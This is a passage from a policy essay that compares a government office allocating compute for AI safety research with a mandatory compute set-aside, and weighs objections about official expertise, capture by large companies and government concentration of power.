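An office makes verification easier and research more independent than a set-aside does. It can read the logs of a cluster it owns, while a set-aside needs auditors inside every company. It can also fund a study that a developer would rather not see. Under a set-aside, a company could obey the law and still choose projects that were unlikely to embarrass it or delay a release.

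A government could combine the two by making developers reserve 5% of their computing for safety work and letting an independent office choose who uses a fifth of that share. By the figures above, the office would control the equivalent of about 61,000 H100s. Researchers would run their experiments inside the companies' systems, so they could study current models without removing the weights. Companies would object to outsiders in their data centres, and security would be difficult. But the office would have far more computing than it could buy, and company teams would keep the other four fifths of the reserved share.

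### Objections to central allocation

Officials may know too little to do any of this well. In a 2025 guest essay for AI Futures Project, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh estimated that only a handful of people in the federal government understood where AI was heading. Government salaries make it hard to recruit more such people. Turnover is also a problem. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job.

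IFP proposes that the government support interpretability, where even experts disagree about methods, by offering prizes or promising to buy any method that meets a stated standard. The government would pay only for success, so officials wouldn't have to choose a method in advance. But teams need computing before they have results, so prizes alone would favour those who already have chips. An office could lend chip-hours to teams pursuing competing approaches, then award prizes to those that succeed. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends similar variety inside a government project, with a separate team for each line of research. Officials would still need enough expertise to write the standard, though that is easier than predicting which team will meet it.

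Large companies could also capture the process. They employ many of the best reviewers, can pay people to write applications, and would have strong views on what the activity list should include. If the list included all training that makes models more helpful, they could meet most of a safety quota with product development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would rule out any new regulatory system that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies or systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. An office could cap each applicant's share, publish its awards and keep developers' staff off its panels. A set-aside without an office is no safer from capture, because the companies make all the choices themselves.

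The risk of concentrating power over computing is harder to address. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the main risks of using compute to govern AI, an approach they generally favour. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that, read literally, the Defense Production Act might let the government take so much of the country's computing that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether courts or Congress would allow this is disputed. An office created to help safety researchers could give a later President the staff and records needed to attempt such a takeover.

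Marsh replies that the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. This is a fair point now, when five developers control so much computing and outsiders know little about how they use it. The argument is less reassuring about an office that might last for decades, and the Pentagon has already used its power over purchasing to punish a developer in a dispute about safety limits.

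The office's design can reduce the risk. AI Futures Project notes that a fixed percentage applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't easily use it against one it dislikes. Judgements about each company's risk are easier to abuse. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small users of computing alone, reviewing the controls periodically and building in procedural safeguards. Congress could go further and cap the share that the office controls, set an expiry date and give companies a quick appeal to a court. It could also let the office award computing for safety work but forbid it to cut a company's own supply below a fixed level. An office with those limits would be less useful in an emergency, when a government might want to move many chips at once, but a hostile administration could do much less harm with it.
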